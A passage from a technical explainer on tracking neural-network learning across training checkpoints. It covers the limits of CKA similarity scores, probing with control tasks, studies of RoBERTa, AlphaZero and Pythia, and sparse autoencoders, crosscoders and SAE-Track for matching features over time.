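The checkpoints showed a general but uneven trend. The pattern was clearer in a later stage, when the developers continued training in three separate runs and gradually reduced the learning rate to zero. The representations changed a good deal between checkpoints while the rate was high, and changed less as it fell. This is expected when the updates shrink to zero, so it doesn't show that the model's representation of meaning had stabilised for any other reason.

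The method also ignores which word is which. At the middle checkpoint of the toy example, the sparrow and the trout join at 0.20, and the birch joins them at 2.00. Swapping the trout and the birch would leave both distances unchanged, even though the network would now group the sparrow with a tree. CKA would detect the swap because it matches each input with itself across checkpoints. Distance from the untrained model is also limited, because two checkpoints can be equally far from that model and still be very different from each other.

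### When the score misleads

A few extreme points can dominate CKA because it multiplies dot products, so large ones outweigh the rest. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) examined such weaknesses in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. Suppose a researcher records a layer of 50 equally variable, uncorrelated units on 1,000 inputs. If 20 randomly chosen points move far enough in one direction while the other 980 stay where they are, linear CKA between the old and new arrangements falls below 0.01. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) uses a test of this type, with 98% of the points unchanged, to argue for measures based on rank. These depend only on which of two points is closer to a third, so moving a point ever further away has a limited effect. However, they also don't detect real changes in distance that leave the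 order unchanged.

The number of inputs matters as much as their positions. For two unrelated layers of random activity, each with p units, linear CKA on n inputs is roughly p / (p + n). With 4,096 units, as in Amber, that gives about 0.80 for 1,000 inputs and 0.04 for 100,000. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) finds the same inflated scores and traces them to each input's dot product with itself, which dominates the table of dot products when the vectors are long and the inputs few. A corrected version, debiased CKA, largely removes the effect, but it needs at least four inputs, so it can't be used on the toy example.

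The score also depends on the choice of inputs. A test set of birds and fish with no trees would give the distinction between sparrow and trout much more weight. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that linear CKA was stable across random samples of 10,000 images. A version of CKA that emphasises close neighbours still varied slightly with 30,000 images, because fine detail depends more on the particular images. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) shows that variants of CKA also give different results on the same data. Some software reports the score as an angle, so the toy score of 0.93 becomes 21 degrees. Curves from two studies are comparable only if the studies used the same variant and similar inputs.

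A low CKA score needn't mean that the network behaves differently. Davari and colleagues altered representations in ways that changed CKA a great deal but left the models' behaviour substantially the same. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows by calculation that irrelevant noise can also lower CKA. If a layer's activity varies in k directions and the researcher tests it on P inputs, enough added noise pushes linear CKA down to around √(k/P) or less. For 4 directions and 10,000 inputs, that is 0.02. A drop in CKA during training could therefore come from noise that the later layers ignore.

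### Reading a similarity curve

Despite these faults, a researcher can use a similarity curve to find when a layer changes. If debiased CKA with the final layer rises steeply between two checkpoints and then levels off, and this holds for several sets of inputs, most of the movement in that layer's main directions happened between those checkpoints. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints as well would reveal a layer that moves away from its final form and returns. With several seeds, the researcher can also check whether the runs agree at a given step, provided there is a ceiling like Saphra and Lopez's 0.64 to compare the scores with.

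The curve doesn't identify what the layer represents. The same rise could mean the layer had begun to separate plants from animals, nouns from verbs or long sentences from short ones. Saphra and Lopez's taggers narrow the possibilities because the researchers know what each tagger learned to predict. But a layer can resemble a tagger for reasons unrelated to the tagger's labels, as the shuffled taggers showed.

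Kornblith and colleagues built an image network with each layer repeated eight times. Using CKA, they found that more than half of its layers closely resembled the last one. This could have meant that the network reached a good representation early or that the extra layers did nothing useful, so they also trained a simple classifier on each layer. The classifiers' accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the later layers added nothing. The deeper network was also less accurate than a shallower version.

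## Testing checkpoints for concepts chosen in advance

The classifiers that Kornblith and colleagues trained on each layer are probes, like those that Saphra and Lopez trained at each epoch. The network's weights stay fixed while a probe learns to detect a property. Training a probe at every checkpoint gives a curve of its accuracy, which indicates when the property became readable from that layer. The curve is more specific than a similarity score because it concerns a named property, such as "noun" or "the queen can be captured". But it can't reveal anything that nobody thought to look for, unlike methods that find features without labels.

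### Training the same probe many times

Suppose a researcher wants to know when a language model begins to separate nouns from verbs. She collects sentences in which linguists have labelled every word and sets some aside for testing. At each checkpoint she runs all the sentences through the model, records the activation vector h of each word at one layer, and fits a new probe to the training sentences. The usual choice is a linear probe:

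probability of "noun" = σ(w · h + b)

Here w holds one weight per unit, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The curve's height at that checkpoint is the probe's accuracy on the sentences she set aside. The sentences, labels and fitting procedure never change, so any change in accuracy must come from the model's representations, as McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*.

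For a property with a range of values, such as a score for how safe a chess king is, researchers often report r² instead:

r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores 0.

Probes must be tested on new items. A straight line can separate any three points, however they are labeled, as long as the points don't all lie on one line. A probe trained and tested on the sparrow, the trout and the birch would therefore classify all three correctly as bird or not bird at every checkpoint, including the random one at the start. In a layer with 4,096 units, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels for 4,097 inputs.

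### Scrambled labels

Even on new sentences, a probe can do well by memorising. It might learn that "walk" is a verb simply by recognising the word "walk", an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, relabels the whole data set accordingly and trains the same kind of probe on it. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

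selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

Hewitt and Liang found that, for predicting parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as probes with a hidden layer but more selective.

Other researchers shuffle the answers, and *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) does this ten times and averages the results. The right way to scramble depends on what shortcut the probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes still beat their controls.

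The random-label check can also mislead. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier, reached 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels and about 94% on the real ones. It therefore appeared to be the least selective probe in the comparison, but the researchers' other tests suggested the opposite. They concluded that accuracy on random labels doesn't necessarily come from the probe alone. A representation that records which word it stands for already contains much of what the probe needs.

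### The untrained network

The other control is to run the same probe on a network with random weights. Random weights still turn different words into different vectors, so a strong probe can often recover a property the network never learned. Liu, Wang and colleagues found in *Probing Across Time* (2021) that probes with a hidden layer scored far higher than linear ones even on an untrained copy of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. In some cases, the scores on the untrained model were almost the highest they saw. They used linear probes because the stronger ones couldn't show what the model learned during training.

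Scrambled labels don't replace this control. High selectivity may indicate that a representation genuinely encodes the property, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) claims, but it doesn't show that the network learned the property. A linear probe can read the number of pieces on a chessboard straight from the input but can't predict random numbers from it, so the probe would be highly selective even before the network was trained.

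McGrath and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that each layer calculates its activity from the layer before, so a network can lose information about its input but never add any. Shuffling a photograph's pixels in a known way keeps all the information but makes it much harder to use. A rising curve therefore shows that a property has become easier for a simple probe to extract.

In the toy example, the sparrow and the trout are 0.20 apart at the middle checkpoint and 1.80 apart at the end. For the probe's sum w · h + b to differ by 2 between them, w must have a length of at least 2 / 0.20 = 10 at the middle checkpoint but only about 1.1 at the end. Researchers usually penalise large weights to prevent memorising, so the probe could easily fail at the middle checkpoint and succeed at the end. Its curve would then rise even though the network had separated the two animals at both checkpoints.

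### RoBERTa

Leo Liu and colleagues retrained the base version of RoBERTa, which has 125 million weights, for a million steps on 205 gigabytes of text. They saved about 62 checkpoints, one every 20,000 steps plus extra ones in the first 12,800. They ran five existing sets of tests on each checkpoint and noted when the model reached 97% of its best score.

| Test set | Example task | What it tests | Time to 97% of best score |
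|---|---|---|---|
| LKT | Label each word's part of speech | Hidden states, with a linear probe | 20% of training |
| BLiMP | Prefer "Aaron broke the unicycle" to "Aaron broken the unicycle" | Outputs | 36% |
| LAMA | Fill in the missing word in a factual sentence | Outputs | Over half, for most tasks |
| CAT | Prefer "money can be used for buying cars" to "buying stars" | Outputs | Over half, for most tasks |
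| oLMpics | Choose whether a chicken "never" or "always" has horns | Outputs | Many tasks never learned |

Leo Liu and colleagues concluded that the model learned grammar quickly and facts and common sense slowly, and that it mostly failed to learn to reason. It did better on the "never" or "always" task before training than at any point afterward. The order of learning was much the same when they trained on Wikipedia, news or stories alone, and on 4, 12 or 36 gigabytes of text.

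Only the first row of the table uses hidden states. The grammar result is fairly safe, because scores on BLiMP, which needs no probe, also improved early. The result for facts shows when the model could fill in the right word, but its hidden states may have contained some of those facts earlier.

The 97% measure also makes properties that are easy to read from the start seem to be learned earlier than they are. Suppose a probe scores 80% on the untrained network and 95% at best. It reaches 97% of its best score at about 92%, after four-fifths of the improvement. The researchers compared RoBERTa with a linear classifier on random word vectors, which helps to show how well a probe can do on an untrained representation, but their timing measure doesn't subtract that baseline.

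The results also depend on the choice of tests. In 2020, Chiang, Huang and Lee tracked a similar model, ALBERT, and found that its linguistic and factual knowledge did not generally improve as pretraining continued. Leo Liu and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to ALBERT's factual test, which used part of a collection on which RoBERTa's scores also levelled off early.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

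AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. McGrath and colleagues investigated whether it had acquired human concepts. Its network has 20 main layers with 16,384 activations each. They trained it for a million steps and saved a checkpoint every thousand steps.

The researchers could label positions automatically. Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, calculates scores for concepts such as king safety, mobility and threats, and the researchers defined 116 more. They took positions from 100,000 human games and fitted a linear probe for each concept at every layer of many checkpoints, with a penalty that pushed most of the probe's weights to zero. For comparison, they fitted the same probes to the raw board and to random targets. They plotted the probes' scores by layer and training step in what they call a what-when-where plot.

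Many concepts became more readable from about step 32,000, 3% of the way through training. The r² for Stockfish's overall score was very low early on, passed 0.75 in the tenth layer by step 64,000, and levelled off around step 128,000. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, never became readable. A second training run gave very similar plots.

The grid also showed that in well-trained networks, the r² for threats and for piece imbalance peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply, which a probe on the last layer alone would have missed. The later layers may have used the information and discarded it, or kept it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

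McGrath and colleagues also looked at the test positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the predicted score was better for White than Stockfish's, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function doesn't need to account for such captures, because its search follows exchanges to the end, but AlphaZero's network does.

### The comparison with human play

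McGrath and colleagues tested which concepts mattered to AlphaZero's evaluation of a position by predicting that evaluation from the concept scores at each checkpoint. Piece values contributed to the prediction from step 16,000, and king safety, threats and mobility from step 32,000. By step 128,000, the fitted piece values had settled close to those taught in chess books.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, reached a similar view before he saw these results. He studied 100 games from each pairing of successive checkpoints and judged that the version at step 16,000 valued pieces crudely, that the version at 32,000 valued them soundly, and that the main improvement by 64,000 was in king safety. His assessment is good supporting evidence because it comes from the games and not from a probe.

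The researchers also compared AlphaZero's opening moves with recorded games going back to 1475. They measured the variety of first moves in bits, where 4.32 bits means all 20 possible moves are equally likely and 0 means everyone plays the same one.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | 0.33 bits (1400 to 1800) | 1.87 bits (end of the 20th century) |
| AlphaZero, three seeds | 4.32 bits (untrained) | 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits (step 1,000,000) |

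Early human players overwhelmingly opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and later players gradually broadened their choices, while AlphaZero narrowed its choices during training. The contrast is real, but it comes partly from AlphaZero's starting point, since a network that begins with all moves equally likely can only become less varied. The early human figure is also based on 135 games, and deliberate randomness in AlphaZero's training games keeps its measured variety high at the end of training.

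Runs with different random seeds ended up preferring different moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known chess opening, two of four runs strongly preferred the Berlin defence, and the other two preferred moving the a-pawn. The basic concepts appeared in a similar order in both probed runs, but that order didn't determine every later choice.

### A shared order of skills

The AlphaZero and RoBERTa studies each follow one kind of network. In 2026, Emmy Liu and colleagues compared several families of language models and found that they learn tasks in a similar order. They studied OLMo 2 with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights, OLMo 3 7B, LLM360's Amber and CrystalCoder, and Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion weights. They used about 20 checkpoints per model, from at most the first trillion tokens of training. They mainly measured behaviour, using 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones that each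 require an exact answer. A task counts as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passes 80%.

Copying appeared first, followed by changing letters to upper case, then word endings, translation and, much later, multi-step arithmetic. The rank correlation between two models' orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. In 54 of 76 comparisons, the composite task appeared no earlier than either of its parts. It appeared before one part in 19 comparisons and before both in three.

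The agreement depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 50% accuracy, the average correlation was 0.86. When the threshold was half of each model's own best score, the average fell to 0.53, and the correlation between Pythia 1.4B and OLMo 2 13B fell from 0.72 to 0.09. Emmy Liu and colleagues explain that a weak model can reach half of its low best score very early, which is a fair reason to prefer a fixed threshold. But a fixed threshold is also biased, because all the tasks that a model never learns tie for last place in its order, so tasks that are too hard for both models increase the agreement between them. Some tasks also have very few questions, such as ten for basic arithmetic, so one lucky answer can change when a model appears to learn them.

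The researchers made a separate forecast from hidden states. For each task, they averaged the model's hidden states just before its answer, usually in one layer, over the prompts it answered correctly. Tasks with similar averages tended to have similar learning curves. The researchers then left out one composite task at a time and predicted its curve as a combination of the others, weighted by similarity. The average squared correlation between predicted and actual curves ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across models.

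A correlation ignores the height of a curve, so it can hide large errors. A forecast for OLMo 2 13B based only on simple tasks had a squared correlation of 0.86 but was off by 24 percentage points on average. The method also uses the same vector for a task at every checkpoint, so it doesn't show the representation developing. Because it needs prompts that the model has already answered correctly, it can't forecast a skill that the model doesn't yet have.

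### Word endings and settling vectors

Shirin Abkenar and colleagues used early checkpoints that were much closer together. They took 27 for six Pythia sizes, starting with steps 0, 1, 2 and 4, and 21 for the first stage of OLMo 3 7B. They also examined OLMo 2 and five seeds of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. Their test of word endings had 32 pairs, such as "She can buy" and "She can buys". They included the space or full stop after the sentence in each pair, because "I love book" could be the start of "I love book covers".

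In the finished Pythia and OLMo 3 models, the correct ending was 30 to 35 times as probable as the wrong one on average. But after "Smiles indicate", the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia and the two smallest versions gave "happy" a higher probability than "happiness", while the versions with 410 million, 1 billion and 12 billion weights favored the correct word. Every model gave "This book is my" a higher probability than "This book is mine", probably because "is my" is so common. The researchers attribute both errors to word frequencies but don't test this by changing the training text.

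These results concern only outputs. Their other measurement is how similar each word's internal vector is to its final version, but like any comparison with the finished network, it can't show what the model had learned. The ending preferences in Pythia levelled off before 10 billion tokens. Emmy Liu and colleagues' checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart, so they couldn't have shown the order of changes this early.

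A rising curve can mislead even without a probe. In another of the tests, Shirin Abkenar and colleagues gave models ten words and asked for the three most different. The probability of the best answers rose throughout training, but so did the probability of all 120 possible sets of three, because the models were learning to repeat words from a list. The ten best sets received just under 10% of the combined probability of all 120 at both the start and the end of training, compared with the 8% (10/120) expected by chance.

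### Readable but not necessarily used

A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the concept. The network might instead represent something that usually accompanies the concept, and a test on new positions won't reveal this if the two also occur together there. Or the concept might be represented only as a by-product that no later layer uses.

Probing checkpoints throughout training helps with part of this problem. If the probe does as well on the untrained network as on the finished one, training doesn't explain its accuracy, and an analyst with only the finished network could easily miss that. If a concept becomes readable long after the behaviour it supposedly produces, that explanation is doubtful, unless the network held the concept earlier in a form the probe couldn't read.

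Timing is much weaker as evidence that a concept contributed to a behaviour than as evidence that it didn't. AlphaZero took up standard openings between about steps 25,000 and 60,000, when dozens of concepts also became readable, and any or none of them might have contributed. Predicting the network's evaluation from the concepts comes closer to showing that the network uses them, because the evaluation is an output. But a weight on king safety could still reflect something else that varies with king safety.

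To show that a network uses a concept, a researcher has to intervene, and McGrath and colleagues explain why that is awkward in chess. Suppose Black's queen is under attack and also shields its king. Moving the queen to safety would expose the king to check, so the researcher can't change one concept without changing the other. The researcher can instead alter the activations that the probe reads and see what happens in later layers. This tests whether the network uses that part of its activity, but it may push the network into an unfamiliar state, a risk that Saphra describes. A reasonable safeguard is to make an equally large change in a random direction and compare the effects. Because the probe's weights differ between checkpoints, the researcher would have to repeat both edits at each one.

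## Matching learned features between checkpoints

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that finds recurring directions, called features, in a model's activity. Unlike a probe, it doesn't need labels, and the researcher works out afterwards what each feature stands for. In a study of training, the researcher also has to recognise the same feature at two checkpoints, which is hard when the autoencoders are trained separately.

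### Why separate dictionaries don't line up

A layer can represent more properties than it has units, provided that only a few of them are present at once. The autoencoder tries to recover these properties. It converts an activation vector x into a long list f of feature activations, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the list:

f = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + e

E and D are tables of weights, b and e are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column i of D is the decoder vector dᵢ of feature i, so a feature with activation fᵢ adds fᵢ × dᵢ to the rebuilt vector. The decoder vectors together make up the dictionary. Training minimises

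‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum over features of fᵢ × ‖dᵢ‖)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, in which ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of the decoder vector, called the decoder norm. Every active feature adds to the penalty, so the autoencoder learns to use only a few features per token. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the penalty.

This procedure doesn't fix the order of the features. An autoencoder trained on one checkpoint might use feature 12 for plural nouns, and one trained on the next might use feature 907, or two features, one for people and one for objects. Pairing features with similar decoder vectors helps only if their directions stay roughly the same during training, and often they don't. Matching is also error-prone because dictionaries trained from different seeds learn partly different features, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes, citing work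 by Paulo and Belrose. So if a feature has no partner in the next dictionary, the model may have lost it, or the second autoencoder may have divided the same activity differently.

### One dictionary for several checkpoints

Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024 to compare layers and models, and others soon applied it to checkpoints. The researcher runs the same text through every checkpoint and records each token's activation vector at each one. With three checkpoints, the crosscoder computes

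f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + E₃x₃ + b)

x̂ₜ = Dₜ f + eₜ

and training minimises

(sum over checkpoints of ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖²) + λ × (sum over checkpoints and features of fᵢ × ‖dᵢ(t)‖)

All the checkpoints share the list f, so feature i has the same activation on a given token at every checkpoint. Its decoder vector dᵢ(t) can change in both direction and length between checkpoints.

Suppose a feature responds to plural nouns, and its decoder norms at three successive checkpoints are 0.05, 0.80 and 1.15. If its activation on the word "teachers" is 2, it adds a vector of length 0.1 at the first checkpoint, 1.6 at the second and 2.3 at the third. The feature's sparsity penalty on that token is λ × 2 × (0.05 + 0.80 + 1.15), or 4λ. The model has no direction for plural nouns at the first checkpoint, so a longer decoder vector there would worsen the reconstruction and raise the penalty. Training therefore pushes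 that norm towards zero. Together, the three norms indicate that the feature appeared between the first and second checkpoints. Norms of 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 would indicate that the model kept the feature, and norms of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.03 would indicate that the model lost it.

Researchers often combine a feature's decoder norms at two checkpoints into one number, the relative decoder norm, which is the later norm divided by the sum of the two. A value near 1 means that only the later checkpoint has the feature, and a value near 0.5 means that both have it. For the plural feature, the value is 0.80 / 0.85, or 0.94, between the first two checkpoints and 1.15 / 1.95, or 0.59, between the last two.

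### Grammar features in three small models

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) used crosscoders to study how language models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. In a typical test item, the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has" after "The octopi". In the one-billion-weight Pythia model, accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) at 128 million training tokens to above 90% at 4 billion, then stayed level until 286 billion. Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints where accuracy or middle-layer activity changed markedly, plus one from the end of training. Their main Pythia crosscoder covers the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens and has a dictionary of 16,384 features. They trained similar crosscoders for OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM, both also with about a billion weights.

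To test how much a crosscoder misses, researchers replaced a layer's activity with the crosscoder's reconstruction of it, ran the rest of the model and measured how much the model's loss rose.

| Model and checkpoints (billions of tokens) | Rise at first | Rise at second | Rise at third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: 1, 4, 286 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| OLMo: 4, 33, 3,048 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| BLOOM: 6, 55, 341 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

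Bayazit and colleagues describe the rise in loss as mostly below 0.2, which is accurate for the earlier checkpoints but not for the last ones. A rise of 0.54 multiplies the probability of the correct next token by about 0.58 on average. They explain that the early checkpoints already have a high loss, so a poor reconstruction raises it less. In any case, the features describe the last checkpoint least completely.

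### Relative indirect effects

A large decoder norm shows that a feature is prominent at a checkpoint but not that it helps with a particular task. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimated each feature's indirect effect on the agreement test. They define a score

m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb)

and the indirect effect (IE) is the value of m with the feature set to zero minus its value with the feature left alone. For example, suppose the model gives the correct verb a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.1, and that these change to 0.5 and 0.2 without the feature. Then m rises from −1.79 to −0.92, and the indirect effect is about 0.88. A positive effect means that the feature was helping.

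Switching off thousands of features one at a time would be slow, so they approximated the effects with integrated gradients, a method that averages the slope of m at ten points between the feature's normal activation and zero. The Relative Indirect Effect (RelIE) is then each checkpoint's share of the total:

RelIE at checkpoint t = |IE at t| / (sum of |IE| over all the checkpoints)

If the plural feature has effects of 0.05, 0.45 and 0.40, its RelIE values are 0.06, 0.50 and 0.44.

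To check RelIE, they took the ten features with the largest estimated effects on each task, ablated them one at a time at pairs of checkpoints, and compared the true effects with both RelIE and the relative decoder norm. The average rank correlation was 0.945 for RelIE and 0.787 for the decoder norm in Pythia, and 0.952 and 0.843 in OLMo, although the decoder norm did slightly better in OLMo between 4 and 33 billion tokens. The test favours RelIE because they chose the features by their estimated effects.

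RelIE also discards the sign of the effect. A feature that helps by 0.4 at one checkpoint and hurts by 0.4 at another scores 0.5 at each, so it looks like a stable part of the mechanism even though its role has reversed.

### From word pieces to kinds of word

Bayazit and colleagues read the texts that activated the most influential features and described what each one responded to. The people labelling the features did not see the RelIE values. These are some of the features from the Pythia crosscoder:

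| Responds to | RelIE at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man", alone or inside a longer word | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

After 1 billion tokens of training, the model relies largely on features that detect particular word pieces and irregular nouns. Later it relies more on features that detect whole classes of word. Most of the 100 most influential features matter at both 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but many matter at only one of the two, even though the model's accuracy is nearly the same at both.

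This finding depends on having checkpoints. The checkpoint at 4 billion tokens was already above 90% accurate on agreement and hardly used the preposition detector. An analyst with only the finished model could find that detector, ablate it and show that agreement gets worse. They would naturally but wrongly conclude that the model learned agreement by learning to detect prepositions. The accuracy curve wouldn't reveal the mistake, since it is flat over the period when the features changed. The model may still have become more confident during that time, because accuracy depends only on which verb is more probable.

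The change is a tendency with exceptions. Of the nine influential features specific to the checkpoint at 286 billion tokens, two respond to line breaks and one has no clear interpretation. OLMo seems to have kept more of its simple detectors than Pythia did.

Many of BLOOM's early features, such as a detector for main verbs in English, worked in only one language, while later features more often covered several. The ten most influential features for number agreement overlapped much more across languages at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, although the model did about equally well on the test at both points. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and the ones Hindi shared were mostly detectors for punctuation and parentheses. A feature for the idea of a boss ("chief", "jefe", "chefe") was also influential, but Bayazit and colleagues suspect this is only because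 the word is common in their test sentences.

### Thirty-two checkpoints, including the untrained one

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on many more checkpoints. They used 32 from Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights, including all 20 before step 10,000, starting with the untrained network at step 0. The largest dictionary had 98,304 features for a layer of 768 units. At each checkpoint, the crosscoder reconstructed the layer's activity about as well as an autoencoder trained on that checkpoint alone, with similar sparsity.

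They also tested whether a feature's decoder norm at a checkpoint reflects how well the feature can be read from the model's activations there. For each feature and checkpoint, they trained a linear probe to predict from those activations whether the feature was active. The probe's error fell as the decoder norm rose, with an average correlation of −0.867. A feature with a small norm at a checkpoint is therefore usually hard to read from that checkpoint's activations.

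Most features followed one of two patterns. Initialisation features were present in the untrained network. Their norms dropped suddenly around step 128, recovered and then gradually decayed. Emergent features started to form around step 1,000, and more complex ones tended to peak later. This tendency was weak. Across 100 features, peak time had a correlation of 0.31 with complexity scores assigned by another language model, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. Features that respond to the preceding token mostly formed between steps 1,000 and 5,000, earlier than the features associated with induction.

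Feature directions changed sharply at about the same time. A typical feature's decoder vectors from before and after step 1,000 are nearly perpendicular, and the vectors rotate slowly after that. Matching separate dictionaries by direction would therefore fail when most features appear. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) reports similar timing in Pythia models with 160 and 410 million weights, where features appeared, died and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training (up to about step 1,430) than afterwards.

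Step 1,000 also falls between the first two checkpoints in the Pythia triplet of Bayazit and colleagues, roughly steps 500 and 2,000. Ge and colleagues found that initialisation features mostly carry information about single tokens. The detectors for word pieces at 1 billion tokens may therefore come partly from the untrained network rather than from an early stage of learning grammar.

Ge and colleagues report that most emergent features persist for more than 60% of the checkpoints. More than half of their 32 checkpoints come from the first 7% of training. A feature that formed at step 1,000 and never faded would be present at only 21 of the 32, or 66%, so the typical emergent feature lasted for nearly all of the training that remained after it formed.

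In one agreement test with sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark a phrase such as "near the desk". The largest contributor to the correct answer shifted among three of these later features during training. So Ge and colleagues, like Bayazit and colleagues, found that a model replaced the parts behind an ability it already had. Ablating a few dozen top features disrupted performance, while ablating random features had far less effect. Keeping only the top features preserved the ability on most tasks, but not on a harder one in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something.

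A crosscoder's memory and computing requirements grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints, so Ge and colleagues stopped at 32. A crosscoder trained on 16 of those checkpoints gave nearly the same overall picture, with less detail about when changes happened. *Learning to Read Out* reduces these requirements by applying the crosscoder to the weights that convert the final hidden state into scores for each token. This method needs no text or recorded activations, but it covers only the model's last step.

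### Carrying one autoencoder forward

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) train a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, in sequence. Their method, SAE-Track, starts each autoencoder from the previous one's final weights and trains it briefly on the new checkpoint's activations. As a result, later autoencoders need less than a twentieth of the usual training steps, and a feature tends to keep the same index from one checkpoint to the next.

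Xu and colleagues justify this with a simple bound. If a training step moves the weights by at most η × G, where η is the learning rate and G the largest slope, and the activity changes by at most L times as much as the weights, then one step changes the activity by at most η × L × G. But most neighbouring Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the bound allows up to 1,000 times as much change between them. The method is probably least reliable around step 1,000, where Ge and colleagues found that features turned by almost 90 degrees.

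They mainly studied a Pythia model with 410 million weights. Features for single tokens, such as "century", were present from the start, while features for broader concepts, such as user authentication in computer code, formed gradually. Some features kept their meaning throughout, some changed meaning, and others began as noise and settled on a token or a concept. A feature's direction continued to drift after its meaning had settled, which fits the slow rotation that Ge and colleagues observed.

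| | Crosscoder | SAE-Track |
|---|---|---|
| What keeps a feature's number the same | One list of activations for all checkpoints | Each autoencoder starts from the previous one |
| What can change for a given feature | Its direction and norm | Its direction and the tokens that activate it |
| Data needed at one time | Activity from every checkpoint | Activity from one checkpoint |
| How a change of meaning appears | One feature disappears and another appears | One feature shifts to a new meaning |

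So the same event in the model could count as two features in one study and one in the other. SAE-Track also fixes every decoder norm at 1, so its norms can't indicate how strong a feature is. But a developer could run SAE-Track during training, because it doesn't need later checkpoints.

Studies also differ on how suddenly features form. To track a feature's progress, Xu and colleagues took the 25 tokens that activate it most at the end of training. At each checkpoint, they compared the similarity of those tokens' activation vectors with the similarity of random tokens' vectors. Most features rose smoothly on this measure. Ge and colleagues found both gradual and abrupt cases, and Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, report clear thresholds in training time and model size. Some of the smoothness Xu and colleagues found probably comes from averaging over 25 tokens.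 Their measure also starts from features of the finished model, so it misses any that disappeared during training.

### When a feature only looks new

The sparsity penalty can distort when features seem to appear in a crosscoder. In 2025, Julian Minder and colleagues described such artefacts in crosscoders that compare a model before and after chat training, and the equations suggest that crosscoders comparing checkpoints have the same problem.

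The penalty on decoder norms in a crosscoder's loss can make a feature look new at a checkpoint when an earlier checkpoint already had it in a weak form. Suppose a feature's activation on some token is 1, and the model's activity at a checkpoint contains a vector of length s in the feature's direction. If the decoder norm there is n, the crosscoder's loss for this feature is (s − n)² + λn, which is smallest at n = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is less than λ/2. With λ at 0.4, a feature with real strengths of 0.15 and 1.00 at two successive checkpoints gets norms of 0 and 0.80, so it appears to be absent from the first.

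The penalty also doesn't discourage splitting a shared feature into one feature per checkpoint. With an activation of 2 and norms of 1 at both checkpoints, one shared feature adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the penalty, before multiplying by λ. Two separate features, each with an activation of 2 and a norm of 1 at only one checkpoint, add 2 + 2 = 4. Ge and colleagues use a different penalty, but they also sum it over checkpoints, so the same argument applies to their crosscoders.

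They reply that splitting a feature wastes dictionary space that the crosscoder needs for a better reconstruction. This argument gives reason to expect little splitting in a small dictionary, but it is weaker for a large one, and their data fit this. They found three features that all respond to long stretches of repeated text, each present for a separate period of training. When they searched for similar features, they found more in larger dictionaries, although almost exactly one was active at any checkpoint after step 2,000. They consider such splits rare and largely confined to features that activate often, and think the model may be refining which tokens activate the feature.

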